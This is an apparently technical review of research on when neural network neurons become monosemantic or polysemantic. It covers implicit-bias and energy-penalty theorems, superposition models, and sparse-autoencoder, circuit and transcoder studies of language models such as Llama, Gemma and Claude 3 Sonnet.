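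Training can still minimize the variation norm on particular datasets. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, proved this for training inputs that are perpendicular unit vectors and initial weights that are small and balanced. Gradient flow then fits the data perfectly. As the initial weights shrink toward zero, the fit it finds approaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which also has the smallest variation norm. They believe this holds beyond perpendicular inputs, apart from some degenerate cases.

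### One mixed neuron is cheaper than two pure ones

Suppose x₁ signals a cat and x₂ signals a car, no input contains both, and the network has to output x₁ + x₂. One neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of 1 can do this. Its norm is the length of (1, 1), which is 1.41. Separate neurons for cats and cars would each have a norm of 1, for a total of 2. Minimizing the norm therefore favors the polysemantic neuron.

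No other network can fit these outputs with a smaller sum of absolute coefficients. The outputs for one cat, (1, 0), and one car, (0, 1), must add up to 2. A neuron with unit direction θ and coefficient c adds at most |c| times the sum of θ's two coordinates, which is at most 1.41|c|. The absolute values of the coefficients must therefore add up to at least 2/1.41 = 1.41. A network reaches this minimum only if every neuron in use points along (0.71, 0.71), so the solution with the smallest sum has no neurons that respond only to cats or only to cars.

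One mixed neuron gives a smaller norm than two pure neurons because it can use the same outgoing weight for both inputs. The reduction grows with the number of features that the output treats alike. For 100 such features, the norm is 10 with one mixed neuron and 100 with a hundred pure neurons.

The training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular unit vectors, so the theorem of Boursier and colleagues applies, and training without a penalty finds the mixed neuron if the initial weights are small enough. One could argue that this neuron does have a single meaning, "cat or car", because this output doesn't require the network to distinguish the two.

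A different task can favor neurons with one meaning. If the output is x₁ − x₂, a single neuron can't produce both positive and negative outputs, because the ReLU is never negative and the outgoing weight has only one sign. One neuron has to raise the output for cats and another has to lower it for cars.

The same happens if the network must output x₁ and x₂ separately. Each neuron now has two outgoing weights, and its penalty is the length of that pair times the length of wⱼ. A single neuron always produces its two outputs in the same proportion, so it cannot give (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a car.

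| Task | Neurons | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Output x₁ + x₂ | one along (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |
| Output x₁ + x₂ | one for x₁, one for x₂ | 2 |
| Outputs x₁ and x₂ | one for x₁, one for x₂ | 2 |
| Outputs x₁ and x₂ | one along (0.71, 0.71), one along (0.71, −0.71) | 3.41 |

The last row uses the same kind of 45-degree rotation as the earlier examples. In a linear network, the rotated pair would have a cost of 2, the same as the pure pair. With the ReLU, the second neuron is off for cars, so the first has to produce the whole car output. The first neuron also produces that output for cats, and the second has to cancel it. The pure pair is the only solution with the lowest cost. A cost of 2 requires every neuron's outgoing weights to be proportional to its incoming ones, with none of them negative. Any neuron that responds to both inputs would then add some of the car output for every cat, and no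 other neuron could subtract it.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, found that training behaves in much the same way. Their data consist of many clusters with perpendicular centers, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. They trained the incoming weights of a two-layer ReLU network from small initial values and kept the outgoing weights fixed. They proved that when the network is trained only on class labels, every hidden neuron's weights converge to a nearly equal average of several cluster centers. When it was trained on cluster labels instead, the network learned the individual centers.

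Averaging makes the classifier fragile. A small change to the input, directed against the average, lowers the neuron's response to all its clusters at once. With k clusters, the change needed to make the averaging network misclassify an input is about √k times smaller than for a network with one neuron per cluster. Li and colleagues also observed averaging in networks trained on image datasets, and training with finer labels made those networks more robust.

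### How neurons find their directions

Knowing which network has the smallest norm doesn't explain how training reaches it. When the weights start small, the neurons' directions settle before the network starts to fit the data. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) gives a general account of this phase, which Maennel and colleagues first described in 2018.

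While all the weights are tiny, the network outputs nearly zero, so the remaining error on each example is its target. With the squared loss, neuron j then follows

dwⱼ/dt = aⱼD and daⱼ/dt = wⱼ·D,

where D is the sum of target times input over the examples on which the neuron is active, divided by the total number of examples. A neuron with a positive outgoing weight turns toward D. If turning activates it on new examples or switches it off on others, D changes too. The neuron comes to rest when its direction is that of its own D. Boursier and Flammarion call such resting directions extremal vectors. In earlier studies that traced the whole of training, the data had only one or two of them, and in one case four.

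With the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a target of 1 for each, a neuron that is active on both has D = (0.5, 0.5). Suppose it starts as almost a pure cat neuron, pointing in the direction (0.99, 0.14), with incoming and outgoing weights of equal size. By the time it is 90 times as long, it points within half a degree of (0.71, 0.71), the direction of D. If it started with a length of 10⁻⁶, it still has almost no effect on the output at that point.

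Neurons that start out inactive on cars have D = (0.5, 0) instead, so they become purer cat neurons as they grow. But a neuron grows exponentially at a rate equal to the length of D, which is 0.5 for these neurons and 0.71 for the mixed ones. If both kinds start at length 10⁻⁶, a cat neuron has reached only about 0.02 when a mixed neuron reaches about 1. By then the mixed neurons have fitted both examples, so the errors vanish and the cat neurons stop growing. In a diagonal network, a weight with a small head start outgrows the others in the same way, but here the neurons that outgrow the others are mixed.

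Boursier and colleagues found these phases for perpendicular inputs. A group of neurons that share one direction fits all the positive targets while the other neurons stay near zero, and another group does the same for the negative targets. Each group's direction is the average of the inputs it fits, weighted by their targets.

The general theorem of Boursier and Flammarion covers both the squared and the logistic loss. It requires small enough initial weights, but the threshold doesn't depend on the network's width. It also assumes that the function the neurons increase as they change direction has no saddle points, which is always true for two-dimensional inputs. Neurons that are inactive on every example never move and have no effect on the training predictions.

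Early alignment can also prevent a network from fitting its data. Boursier and Flammarion study three points with inputs near −1, 0 and 1 and a constant second input that acts as a bias. The outer two targets are close to 1 and the middle one is slightly above 0. These data have only one extremal vector, so all the relevant neurons with positive outgoing weights line up with it and then behave as a single neuron. If the middle target is 0.1, the network learns to predict about 0.7 at all three points, which is the best straight-line fit.

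Two neurons, one for each side, could fit the data perfectly. But after alignment, no neuron with a positive outgoing weight points in either direction, and adding more neurons doesn't help. The proof requires each neuron's outgoing weight to start at least as large as its incoming weights. Without this condition, outgoing weights can change sign, and the network fits these three points.

### Neurons that specialize in one frequency

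For some tasks, the network with the smallest weight norm consists of specialized neurons. The clearest case is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by a prime p. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, analyzed a network with one hidden layer and one output for each answer. Each neuron has an incoming weight u_a for each value of a, an incoming weight v_b for each value of b, and outgoing weights w, one for each answer. It computes (u_a + v_b)² and multiplies the result by w.

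This network uses squares instead of ReLUs, so doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight. Morwani and colleagues therefore measure the network by the sum of the cubed lengths of its neurons' weight vectors. This sum grows in proportion to the neurons' contributions, so it is again an L1 norm over neurons. They prove that if the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every solution with the largest margin for its norm has two properties:

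- Each active neuron uses a single frequency. Its weights u, v and w are cosine waves that complete the same number of cycles over the p numbers.
- Every possible frequency occurs in at least one neuron.

Other networks also answer every question correctly without any sparsity in their frequencies, but their margins are smaller.

The proof shows why mixing frequencies in one neuron reduces the margin. A neuron's average contribution to the margin is proportional to a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in u, v and w. If a neuron divides a fixed sum of squared weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2.83, so the two terms together give only 71% of what one frequency would. The cat-and-car neuron reduced the sum of squared weights because both inputs could use the same outgoing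 weight. In modular addition, each frequency needs its own pattern of outgoing weights, so combining two frequencies in one neuron brings no such reduction.

These specialized neurons are not sparse in the inputs, though, because a cosine wave has weight on nearly all the numbers from 0 to p − 1. Each frequency is also spread across eight neurons in the proof's construction, with their waves shifted by different amounts.

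The theorem describes the best solution, and Morwani and colleagues trained networks with a small explicit penalty to see whether gradient descent finds it. With the squared activation, the strongest frequency accounted for almost all of the power in each neuron's incoming weights. With ReLU and an ordinary L2 penalty, it accounted for about 0.9 of the power in most neurons, so these were nearly but not completely specialized. The ReLU result is only empirical, and because both experiments used a penalty, neither tests implicit bias alone.

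*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) finds that a similar network with squared activations learns the frequencies one at a time. Between learning one frequency and the next, the network stays near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes. The weights of a diagonal network also leave zero one at a time, but its wiring fixes the axes in advance. A fully connected network has no built-in waves, so the frequencies have to come from the task.

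On a different task, each neuron can read several inputs. Morwani and colleagues also studied sparse parity, where the inputs are bits equal to 1 or −1 and the label is the product of a few of them. With four relevant bits out of ten and a fourth-power activation, every active neuron in a maximum-margin network reads all four relevant bits with weights of equal size and ignores the other six. The fourth power of a weighted sum contains the product of the four bits only if all four have nonzero weights, so a neuron that read only one bit would contribute nothing to computing the label.

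## When is it optimal for each neuron to carry one feature?

The L1 norm over neurons depends on the size of each neuron's weights, and the previous section showed that it favors specialized neurons on some tasks and mixed ones on others. Penalizing how strongly neurons fire favors specialized neurons more generally, as long as activations cannot be negative. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues proved this in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022). Their work was motivated by the brain, where firing rates are never negative and firing takes energy.

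Their theorem and its successors describe the representation with the smallest penalty among those that perform the task. They assume explicit penalties and an optimizer that finds the minimum, so they don't show that gradient descent has an implicit bias toward such representations. They do identify what a training procedure would have to minimize to favor neurons with one meaning.

### Why mixing costs energy

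Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The energy of a representation is the sum of the squared activations, averaged over inputs. If each neuron carries one source, the activations are (s₁, s₂). Each squared activation averages 1/3, so the energy is about 0.67.

If we rotate the representation by 45 degrees, the neurons carry (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₂ − s₁)/√2. Rotation preserves length, so the energy is still 0.67. But the second neuron reaches −0.71 when s₁ is 1 and s₂ is 0, so we have to add 0.71 to its activation on every input to keep it non-negative. Its average was zero, so the shift adds 0.71² = 0.5 to the energy, which rises to 1.17.

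When the code is turned by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees, its energy is 0.67 + 0.5 sin 2θ. The energy therefore has a sharp corner at the aligned code. For small turns in either direction, it rises in proportion to the angle, by about 0.017 per degree.

Whittington and colleagues prove the general case for any number of independent sources. They take sources with mean zero, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the sources plus a constant. Because the sources are independent, they sometimes all take their worst values at once, so the constant has to be at least a times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is the L1 norm of the neuron's weights on the sources. The neuron's energy is then

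σ² × (L2 norm)² + a² × (L1 norm)².

If the total variance of the neurons is fixed, the sum of the first term over neurons is fixed too. The second term is smallest when each neuron's L1 norm equals its L2 norm, which happens only when the neuron has a single nonzero weight. The L1 norm here comes from the shift that keeps activations non-negative, whereas in a diagonal network it comes from the way weights grow.

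Without the fixed variance, the minimum-energy code would keep every neuron silent. A second theorem replaces the fixed variance with a reconstruction task. The network receives mixtures of the sources and must reconstruct these mixtures exactly through a linear readout with a fixed sum of squared weights. If the mixing directions are perpendicular and of equal length, each neuron again carries at most one source in every minimum-energy linear code, even though the network never receives the sources separately.

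Neither theorem implies that each source has only one neuron. Four copies of a neuron, each with half the activity and half the readout weight, produce the same output as the original with the same total penalty.

Whittington and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on six hidden sources. Shallow linear networks developed a separate group of neurons for each source when training combined non-negativity, a penalty on activity and a penalty on weights. Removing any one of the three left the neurons mixed. A sparsity constraint did not align neurons with sources, so the alignment comes from non-negativity, not from having few active neurons. In networks with five hidden layers, every layer separated the sources when the inputs were linear mixtures. With cubed inputs, the early layers stayed mixed and only the later ones separated the sources.

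### Codes that avoid the shift

The published version of the second theorem did not require the code to be linear in the sources. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found the error, and the corrected paper includes a counterexample. In it, two sources vary between −1 and 1, and rotating them by 45 degrees gives u and v. Four neurons carry ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). The first two differ by u and the last two by v, so a linear readout can recover both sources. Only one neuron of each pair is active at a time, so no neuron needs a shift.

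The energy of this code, the average of u² + v², is 0.67. The best linear code with the same size of readout weights has an energy of 1.33. Every neuron in the lower-energy code responds to both sources. The sum u² + v² is the same at every angle, so the aligned version of this code has exactly the same energy, and the energy no longer favors any axes.

Some of the preference for the aligned code returns when the sources are never negative. In the example with s₁ and s₂ between 0 and 1, the aligned code needs two neurons and the turned code needs three, because s₁ + s₂ is never negative but s₂ − s₁ can be positive or negative and needs a pair. The activity penalty is 0.67 for both codes, but the sum of squared readout weights is 2 for the aligned code and 3 for the turned one, so a penalty on weights would favor the aligned code.

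### Which combinations of values occur

Independence matters in the first theorem only because it guarantees that the sources sometimes take their worst values together. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) gives the exact conditions under which a dataset leads to aligned neurons in a linear code that minimizes activity and weights.

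Picture every pair (s₁, s₂) as a point in the unit square, and now suppose that the data leave out the four corners of the square, by equal amounts so that the sources stay uncorrelated. Each source still ranges from 0 to 1, so the aligned neurons need the same shift as before. A neuron that mixes the sources needs a smaller one, because the extreme combinations never occur. The energy of each code is its variance, which is the same for both, plus the square of each neuron's average activation:

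| Furthest point from the center along each diagonal | Aligned code, energy beyond variance | Code turned by 45 degrees, energy beyond variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (full square) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.32 |

Mixed neurons start to incur a lower penalty than aligned ones when the cuts across the corners reach a distance of 0.5 from the center. At exactly 0.5, the remaining region is a regular octagon that just encloses a circle of radius 0.5. Dorrell and colleagues prove a general version of this. They compute an ellipse (in more dimensions, an ellipsoid) from the minimum of each source and the correlations between sources. The optimal code is aligned exactly when the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains every data point, encloses this ellipse. Otherwise, at least some neurons mix sources. The strength of the weight penalty does not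 affect this condition.

Strongly correlated sources can therefore lead to aligned neurons if data points occupy the corners, while weakly dependent sources can lead to mixing. In one test, removing a single data point changed the optimal code from aligned to mixed. Across many datasets, the paper's condition predicted which codes would be aligned, and a standard measure of statistical dependence did not.

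The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. Dorrell and colleagues trained ReLU networks, with penalties on activity and weights, on images with one lit pixel. The networks had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and where in that region it was. When all combinations of region and position were equally likely, separate neurons carried the two answers. Neurons mixed the answers when the training data left out corner combinations of the nine-by-nine grid, but the answers stayed in separate neurons when it left out the diagonal, a larger change to the data.

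When one feature implies another, a corner of their joint range is missing. Suppose that 10% of a model's inputs contain computer code and 4% contain Python, which is always code. The combination "Python but not code" never occurs. If each neuron fires at strength 1, a neuron for code and a neuron for Python would have a total energy of 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14. A neuron for Python and a neuron for all other code would have a total energy of only 0.10, although the readout needs larger weights to add them back together. These sources violate Dorrell and colleagues' condition, so the optimal representation mixes them to some degree. Someone inspecting the result might still call the second neuron monosemantic, with "code other than Python" as its feature.

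### As many neurons as features

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) extends the argument to networks that receive a nonlinear mixture of the sources and learn only to predict a label. In its model, the label determines the typical size of each source. The sources follow exponential distributions, so they are never negative, usually small and occasionally large. A fixed invertible function turns them into the network's input. The theorem assumes exactly as many neurons as sources, non-negative activations, a fixed amount of variance within each label, and a network that minimizes energy among all those that predict the labels as well as possible.

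The proof uses the labels to show that the best predictor must undo the scrambling up to a linear map A. The activations must be non-negative even when only one source is present, so A has no negative entries. For exponential distributions, the energy is then a constant plus a sum of terms, each a positive number times the product of one neuron's weights on two different sources. No term can be negative, so the energy is smallest when every term is zero, which means each neuron carries at most one source. Because A is invertible, every source has its own neuron.

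Training approached this optimum slowly. Zhou and Klindt used five sources, 100 labels and five ReLU output neurons. They measured alignment by pairing neurons with sources one to one and averaging the correlations, so 1 means perfect alignment. The networks learned the sources almost perfectly up to a linear map, but without weight decay only 3 of 10 runs reached an alignment of 0.90 within a million updates, and the median was 0.88.

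| Weight decay | Runs that reached 0.90 | Median final alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 0.878 |
| 0.003 | 7 of 10 | 0.946 |
| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 0.993 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 0.987 |

With a weight decay of 0.03, the median run needed about 133,500 updates to reach 0.90, which is still a lot for a problem with five sources.

Some of the theorem's assumptions matter more than others in practice. With weight decay at 0.03, alignment stayed at 0.97 when the sources were moderately dependent, as Dorrell and colleagues' results would suggest. It fell to 0.77 when Zhou and Klindt flipped the signs of 10% of the source values, and to 0.05 when they flipped half. The four-neuron code above also removes any preference for the axes when sources take both signs.

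Networks with a linear output layer, whose activations could be negative, still reached an alignment of 0.97 under the same weight decay. The energy argument can't explain this, because the weight decay penalty is the same for every rotation of that layer. The most likely cause is the optimizer, a version of Adam, whose steps depend on the axes.

### Fewer neurons than features

Zhou and Klindt prove that if a layer has fewer neurons than the sources it needs, the best code is generally not even a linear function of the sources. How features share a smaller space depends on how often each one occurs and how much it matters.

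Elhage and colleagues studied this question with a network that compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and rebuilds it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a constant vector. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. When a single feature is present at full strength, the error has two parts. The first, which Elhage and colleagues call feature benefit, shrinks as the columns for the represented features approach unit length. The second, interference, depends on the dot product between two features' directions, because a nonzero dot product lets one feature affect the other's output. In a linear model, any nonzero dot product adds error, and representing more features than there are dimensions never helps. With the ReLU, a negative dot product adds no error while only one feature is present, because the ReLU sets the negative output to zero.

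The two features that shared a single number in the first section illustrate when sharing reduces error. Suppose they are equally important, and each is independently present on a fraction d of inputs, now with any strength between 0 and 1. The network can keep one feature and always guess the average of the other, for an error of d/3 − d²/4, or it can store their difference, as before, for an error of d²/3 with no constants added.

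| Inputs with each feature | Error if one feature is dropped | Error if they share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 57% | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 5% | 0.016 | 0.0008 |

Sharing gives a lower loss when each feature is active less than about 57% of the time, or less than 16% if the second feature is only a tenth as important. Elhage and colleagues compared the same options over a wide range of values and also trained small networks. In both the calculations and the trained networks, the best solution switched abruptly between dropping a feature, sharing a dimension and giving the feature its own dimension. With three features and two dimensions, a sufficiently important feature got its own dimension, and the other two shared the remaining one.

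Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe these outcomes with a quantity they call capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies. For a feature with direction Wᵢ, it is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

A feature perpendicular to all others has capacity 1. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions have capacity 1/2 each, and five features that point to the corners of a regular pentagon have 2/5 each. Capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, and the pentagon's add up to exactly 2, the limit in a plane.

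At the optimum for a fixed total capacity, a small increase in capacity would reduce the error by the same amount for every feature that shares a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if the reduction would be larger than this even at capacity 1, and no capacity if it would be smaller even at capacity 0. Sharing is optimal only when capacity has diminishing returns. If each increase in capacity reduces the error more than the last, the best allocation gives some features a full dimension and ignores the rest.

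Scherlis and colleagues completely solved a model in which the target is a weighted sum of squared features and the network approximates it with a smaller number of squared neurons. The result depends on the features' kurtosis, the measure of extreme values used in the work on the residual stream. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, no features share a dimension. Rare features have a high kurtosis. A feature that is zero on 95% of inputs and plus or minus the same value on the rest has a kurtosis of 20. With six such features and three neurons, a feature shares a dimension if its importance is between about 0.16 and 2.2 times that of each of the other five. A less important feature is not represented, and a more important one gets a full dimension.

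A feature can have a full dimension to itself without lying along a neuron's axis. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, the hidden layer has no activation function, so rotating h doesn't change the network's output. Rotation also preserves the output of the quadratic model, which is a sum of squares. These results determine how many features share a space, and when all of them share, some neurons must respond to several features whatever the axes. But when a feature has capacity 1, something else, such as a penalty on activity, has to align it with an axis.

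### Neurons to spare

A layer with more than enough neurons can still end up with polysemantic ones. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023). Random initialization may by chance favor the same neuron for two unrelated features, and an L1 penalty on the activations, or noise in the hidden layer, then strengthens the overlap during training.

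The same kind of autoencoder shows how the penalty does this. Suppose only one feature is present at a time, and let w be the vector of its weights onto the neurons, which is also the activation vector when the feature is present. With an L1 penalty of strength λ, and ignoring the other features for the moment, gradient flow gives

dwₖ/dt = 4(1 − |w|²) wₖ − λ sign(wₖ).

The first term makes each weight grow in proportion to its size until the vector has nearly unit length. The second shrinks every weight at the same rate, regardless of its size. Once the length has settled, a weight grows only if it is larger than |w|² divided by the L1 norm of w. Take the weights (0.8, 0.5, 0.33), whose length is 1 and whose L1 norm is 1.63. The threshold is 0.61, so the first weight grows and the other two shrink. As they shrink, the L1 norm falls and the threshold rises, until a single weight is left.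 The order of the weights never changes, so the remaining weight belongs to the neuron that had the largest weight at the start.

The penalty has therefore aligned the feature with a neuron. Without it, the axes of h would be no different from any other directions in this model. But each feature aligns with a random neuron, independently of the others. With n features and m neurons, any two features share a neuron with probability 1/m, so the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is n(n − 1)/(2m).

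When two features share a neuron, the signs of their weights determine whether training separates them. If the signs are the same, either feature activates both outputs, and the resulting error pushes the features apart. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the neuron's activation positive and the other makes it negative, and the output ReLU removes the interference, as it does for features in superposition. The error and the L1 penalty are then exactly the same as with separate neurons, so the gradient doesn't separate the features. Half the pairs have opposite signs, which leaves about n²/4m shared neurons.

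With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, the estimate is 25 shared neurons, and the layer would need about 250,000 neurons to bring the expected number down to one. These shared neurons come from the initialization, not from a lack of space, since the layer has ten neurons for every feature. Separate neurons would be strictly better if two features that share a neuron sometimes occurred together, because their effects on that neuron would cancel.

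### Which of these assumptions hold in language models?

Some language models have neurons that meet the non-negativity condition, at least approximately, and others do not. ReLU neurons satisfy it exactly. The GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU that GPT-2 uses, never falls below about −0.17. Many newer models use gated layers, in which each hidden value is the product of two numbers, one of which can take either sign. These values can be strongly negative, so rotating the representation does not require adding an offset to keep them non-negative.

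Language-model training usually includes weight decay but no penalty on activity. In a linear code, weight decay on the weight matrices doesn't replace that penalty, because rotating the neurons leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. The disadvantage of mixing in the two-source example came entirely from the shift. But with ReLU neurons, the effect of weight decay depends on what later layers read out, as in the cat-and-car example.

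The theorems also assume at least as many neurons as features. Elhage and colleagues assume that real models have more features than neurons, because the number of potentially useful features is enormous. They also argue that features of language are rare, since most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, for example. Both conditions favor superposition in their model. But when there are enough neurons, rarity favors alignment, because mixing features takes more energy relative to an aligned code. If each of two independent sources is 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 otherwise, the aligned code has an energy of 0.10 and the linear code turned by 45 degrees has 0.60.

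The range condition is hard to check because nobody has a list of a language model's true sources. Unrelated rare features should fill the necessary corners, because each sometimes occurs without the other. Hierarchical features, which are common in language, do not fill them. For example, Python does not occur without code.

The theorems' linearity assumption holds in one respect, because an MLP layer's output is a linear function of its neurons. But the neurons compute nonlinear functions of the residual stream, and the theorem of Whittington and colleagues fails for nonlinear codes. Their experiments suggest that layers computing nonlinear functions of their inputs stay mixed.

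Every theorem here also concerns the optimal solution. Zhou and Klindt needed weight decay and hundreds of thousands of updates to get close to it with five sources, and in incidental polysemanticity, features remain on the same neuron at a point where the gradient no longer separates them. A language model could therefore meet all the other conditions and still not reach one feature per neuron.

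## Do the features of trained language models line up with neurons?

Theory does not settle whether each neuron of a language model carries one feature, so researchers have examined trained models. They usually train an SAE or a transcoder, which has no built-in preference for the model's neurons, and check how many of its features match a neuron. The first studies found very few matches. In 2026, two studies found that neurons describe a model's computation much better than those results had suggested. The studies disagree mostly because they measured different things.

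### Features without a matching neuron

In 2023, two groups showed that SAEs trained on small language models find features that people can interpret, such as one for DNA sequences. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al.) used a one-layer model, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al.) reported related results. In 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al.) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Its three SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on average for each token (a word or piece of a word).

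Templeton and colleagues trained these SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream has no neurons of its own, but every earlier MLP layer writes to it. An SAE feature could therefore just reflect the activity of one earlier neuron, which would make the SAE unnecessary. To check this, they correlated a random subset of the smallest SAE's features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also saw almost no resemblance between the texts that activated a feature and those that activated its best-matching neuron. They report that the one-layer model had given a similar result.

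Neurons could still be interpretable without matching any SAE feature. To check this, Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand, and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. They also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, write an explanation for each of 100 features and 100 neurons, then use it to predict activations on new text. On average, the predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

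A feature and a neuron can be related even when their correlation is low. Suppose each is either on or off, and rarely on. If the neuron is on whenever the feature is, but the feature is on for only a tenth of the inputs that activate the neuron, their correlation is about 0.3. The comparison of activating texts makes it unlikely that this explains most of the low correlations, but it could explain some.

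Hand inspection can also exaggerate polysemanticity. A neuron that fires for both a bank that lends money and the bank of a river may be detecting the word "bank" rather than combining two concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied 407 ambiguous words in nine models. They measured the overlap between activation vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two uses of one word with different meanings overlapped more than two different words with the same meaning, with averages of 0.117 and 0.076 in LLaMA-2-70B.

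The effect accounts for only part of the measured polysemanticity. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for it in GPT-2, about 10% of the flagged neurons no longer counted as polysemantic, though they consider this a conservative estimate. In the SAEs they examined, 18% to 36% of the active features also did not distinguish a word's two senses, and an SAE with four times as many features did no better.

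### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for the network's behavior on a particular task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares how many units a circuit needs when it is made of neurons and when it is made of SAE features.

Their main experiment tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". Three other sentence templates add a relative clause or a prepositional phrase. For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the units in the circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

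They measured how strongly the model prefers the correct verb by the difference m between the two verbs' logits, the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average value and computed

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none)),

where m(none) is the difference when all units have their average values. Completeness is the same ratio when only the circuit's own units are set to their averages. A perfect circuit therefore has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If the full model's preference is 5, the circuit alone gives 4.5, and averaging out every unit gives 0, the faithfulness is 0.9.

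Earlier circuit studies had used MLP outputs as their neuron baseline, which are the neurons' activations after a weight matrix has projected them back to the width of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations themselves, where the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, and found circuits of comparable quality that were about 100 times smaller.

The likely reason is the projection from the neurons to the residual stream. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which write to a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates. A neuron's output is its activation times one column of the projection's weight matrix, and that column's 4,096 entries are generally all nonzero. One important neuron can therefore appear as thousands of small contributions.

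Even so, circuits of neurons at first had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues had ranked the units with Integrated Gradients, which moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on the altered sentence to its value on the original and averages the gradient of m along the way. They then switched to RelP, which freezes the normalization, attention weights and activation functions at their values on the current sentence and computes a single gradient through the simplified network. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness in the original model, which closed the gap with the SAEs. The model has about 459,000 neurons at each position in the text. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, MLP activations again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs and came close to the SAEs.

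Arora and colleagues also traced how a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method returned 257 neurons for this question. They chose 23 of these with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, scaling the group's activations changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's description. Scaling a single neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 such questions.

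A small circuit does not require monosemantic neurons, though. In the agreement task, the test sentences vary mainly in whether the subject is singular or plural. A neuron that responds to plural subjects and also to something unrelated would work as well as a monosemantic one, because the unrelated input never occurs in the test. The 23 neurons in the Dallas example are a hand-picked minority of the circuit. The experiments show that a few neurons can account for most of a model's behavior on a given task, but not that each neuron has the same role in every context.

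### Transcoder features that match one neuron

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested whether transcoder features line up with neurons by directly comparing the weights of transcoders and MLPs. It examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Transcoders are trained only on an MLP layer's input and output, not on the activations of the neurons in between.

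Each transcoder feature has an encoder, the direction it reads from the stream, and a decoder, the direction it writes. A neuron in these models writes one direction and reads two, because its activation is the product of two numbers with separate weight vectors. When the product is large and positive, the neuron responds mainly to the sum of the two vectors, and when it is large and negative, to their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding directions of the same neuron.

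These matches are not due to chance, because a random direction in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with its best match among the layer's 20,480 signed neurons. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features also form a cluster separate from the other features. But the 0.7 threshold allows loose matches, since at that similarity only about half of a feature's squared length lies along the neuron's direction.

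The table gives their results for the Gemma 3 family, two-thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6. All four transcoders have 262,144 features.

| Model | Neurons in the layer | Share of features that match a neuron | Share of activations from these features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
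| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary but produce most of the activations, because on average they fire more than ten times as often as other features. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the neuron features' growing share of the dictionary to the growing number of neurons, since the transcoders all have the same width. In the largest model, about 97,000 features match a neuron, but there are only 43,008 signed neurons, so several features must often match the same one.

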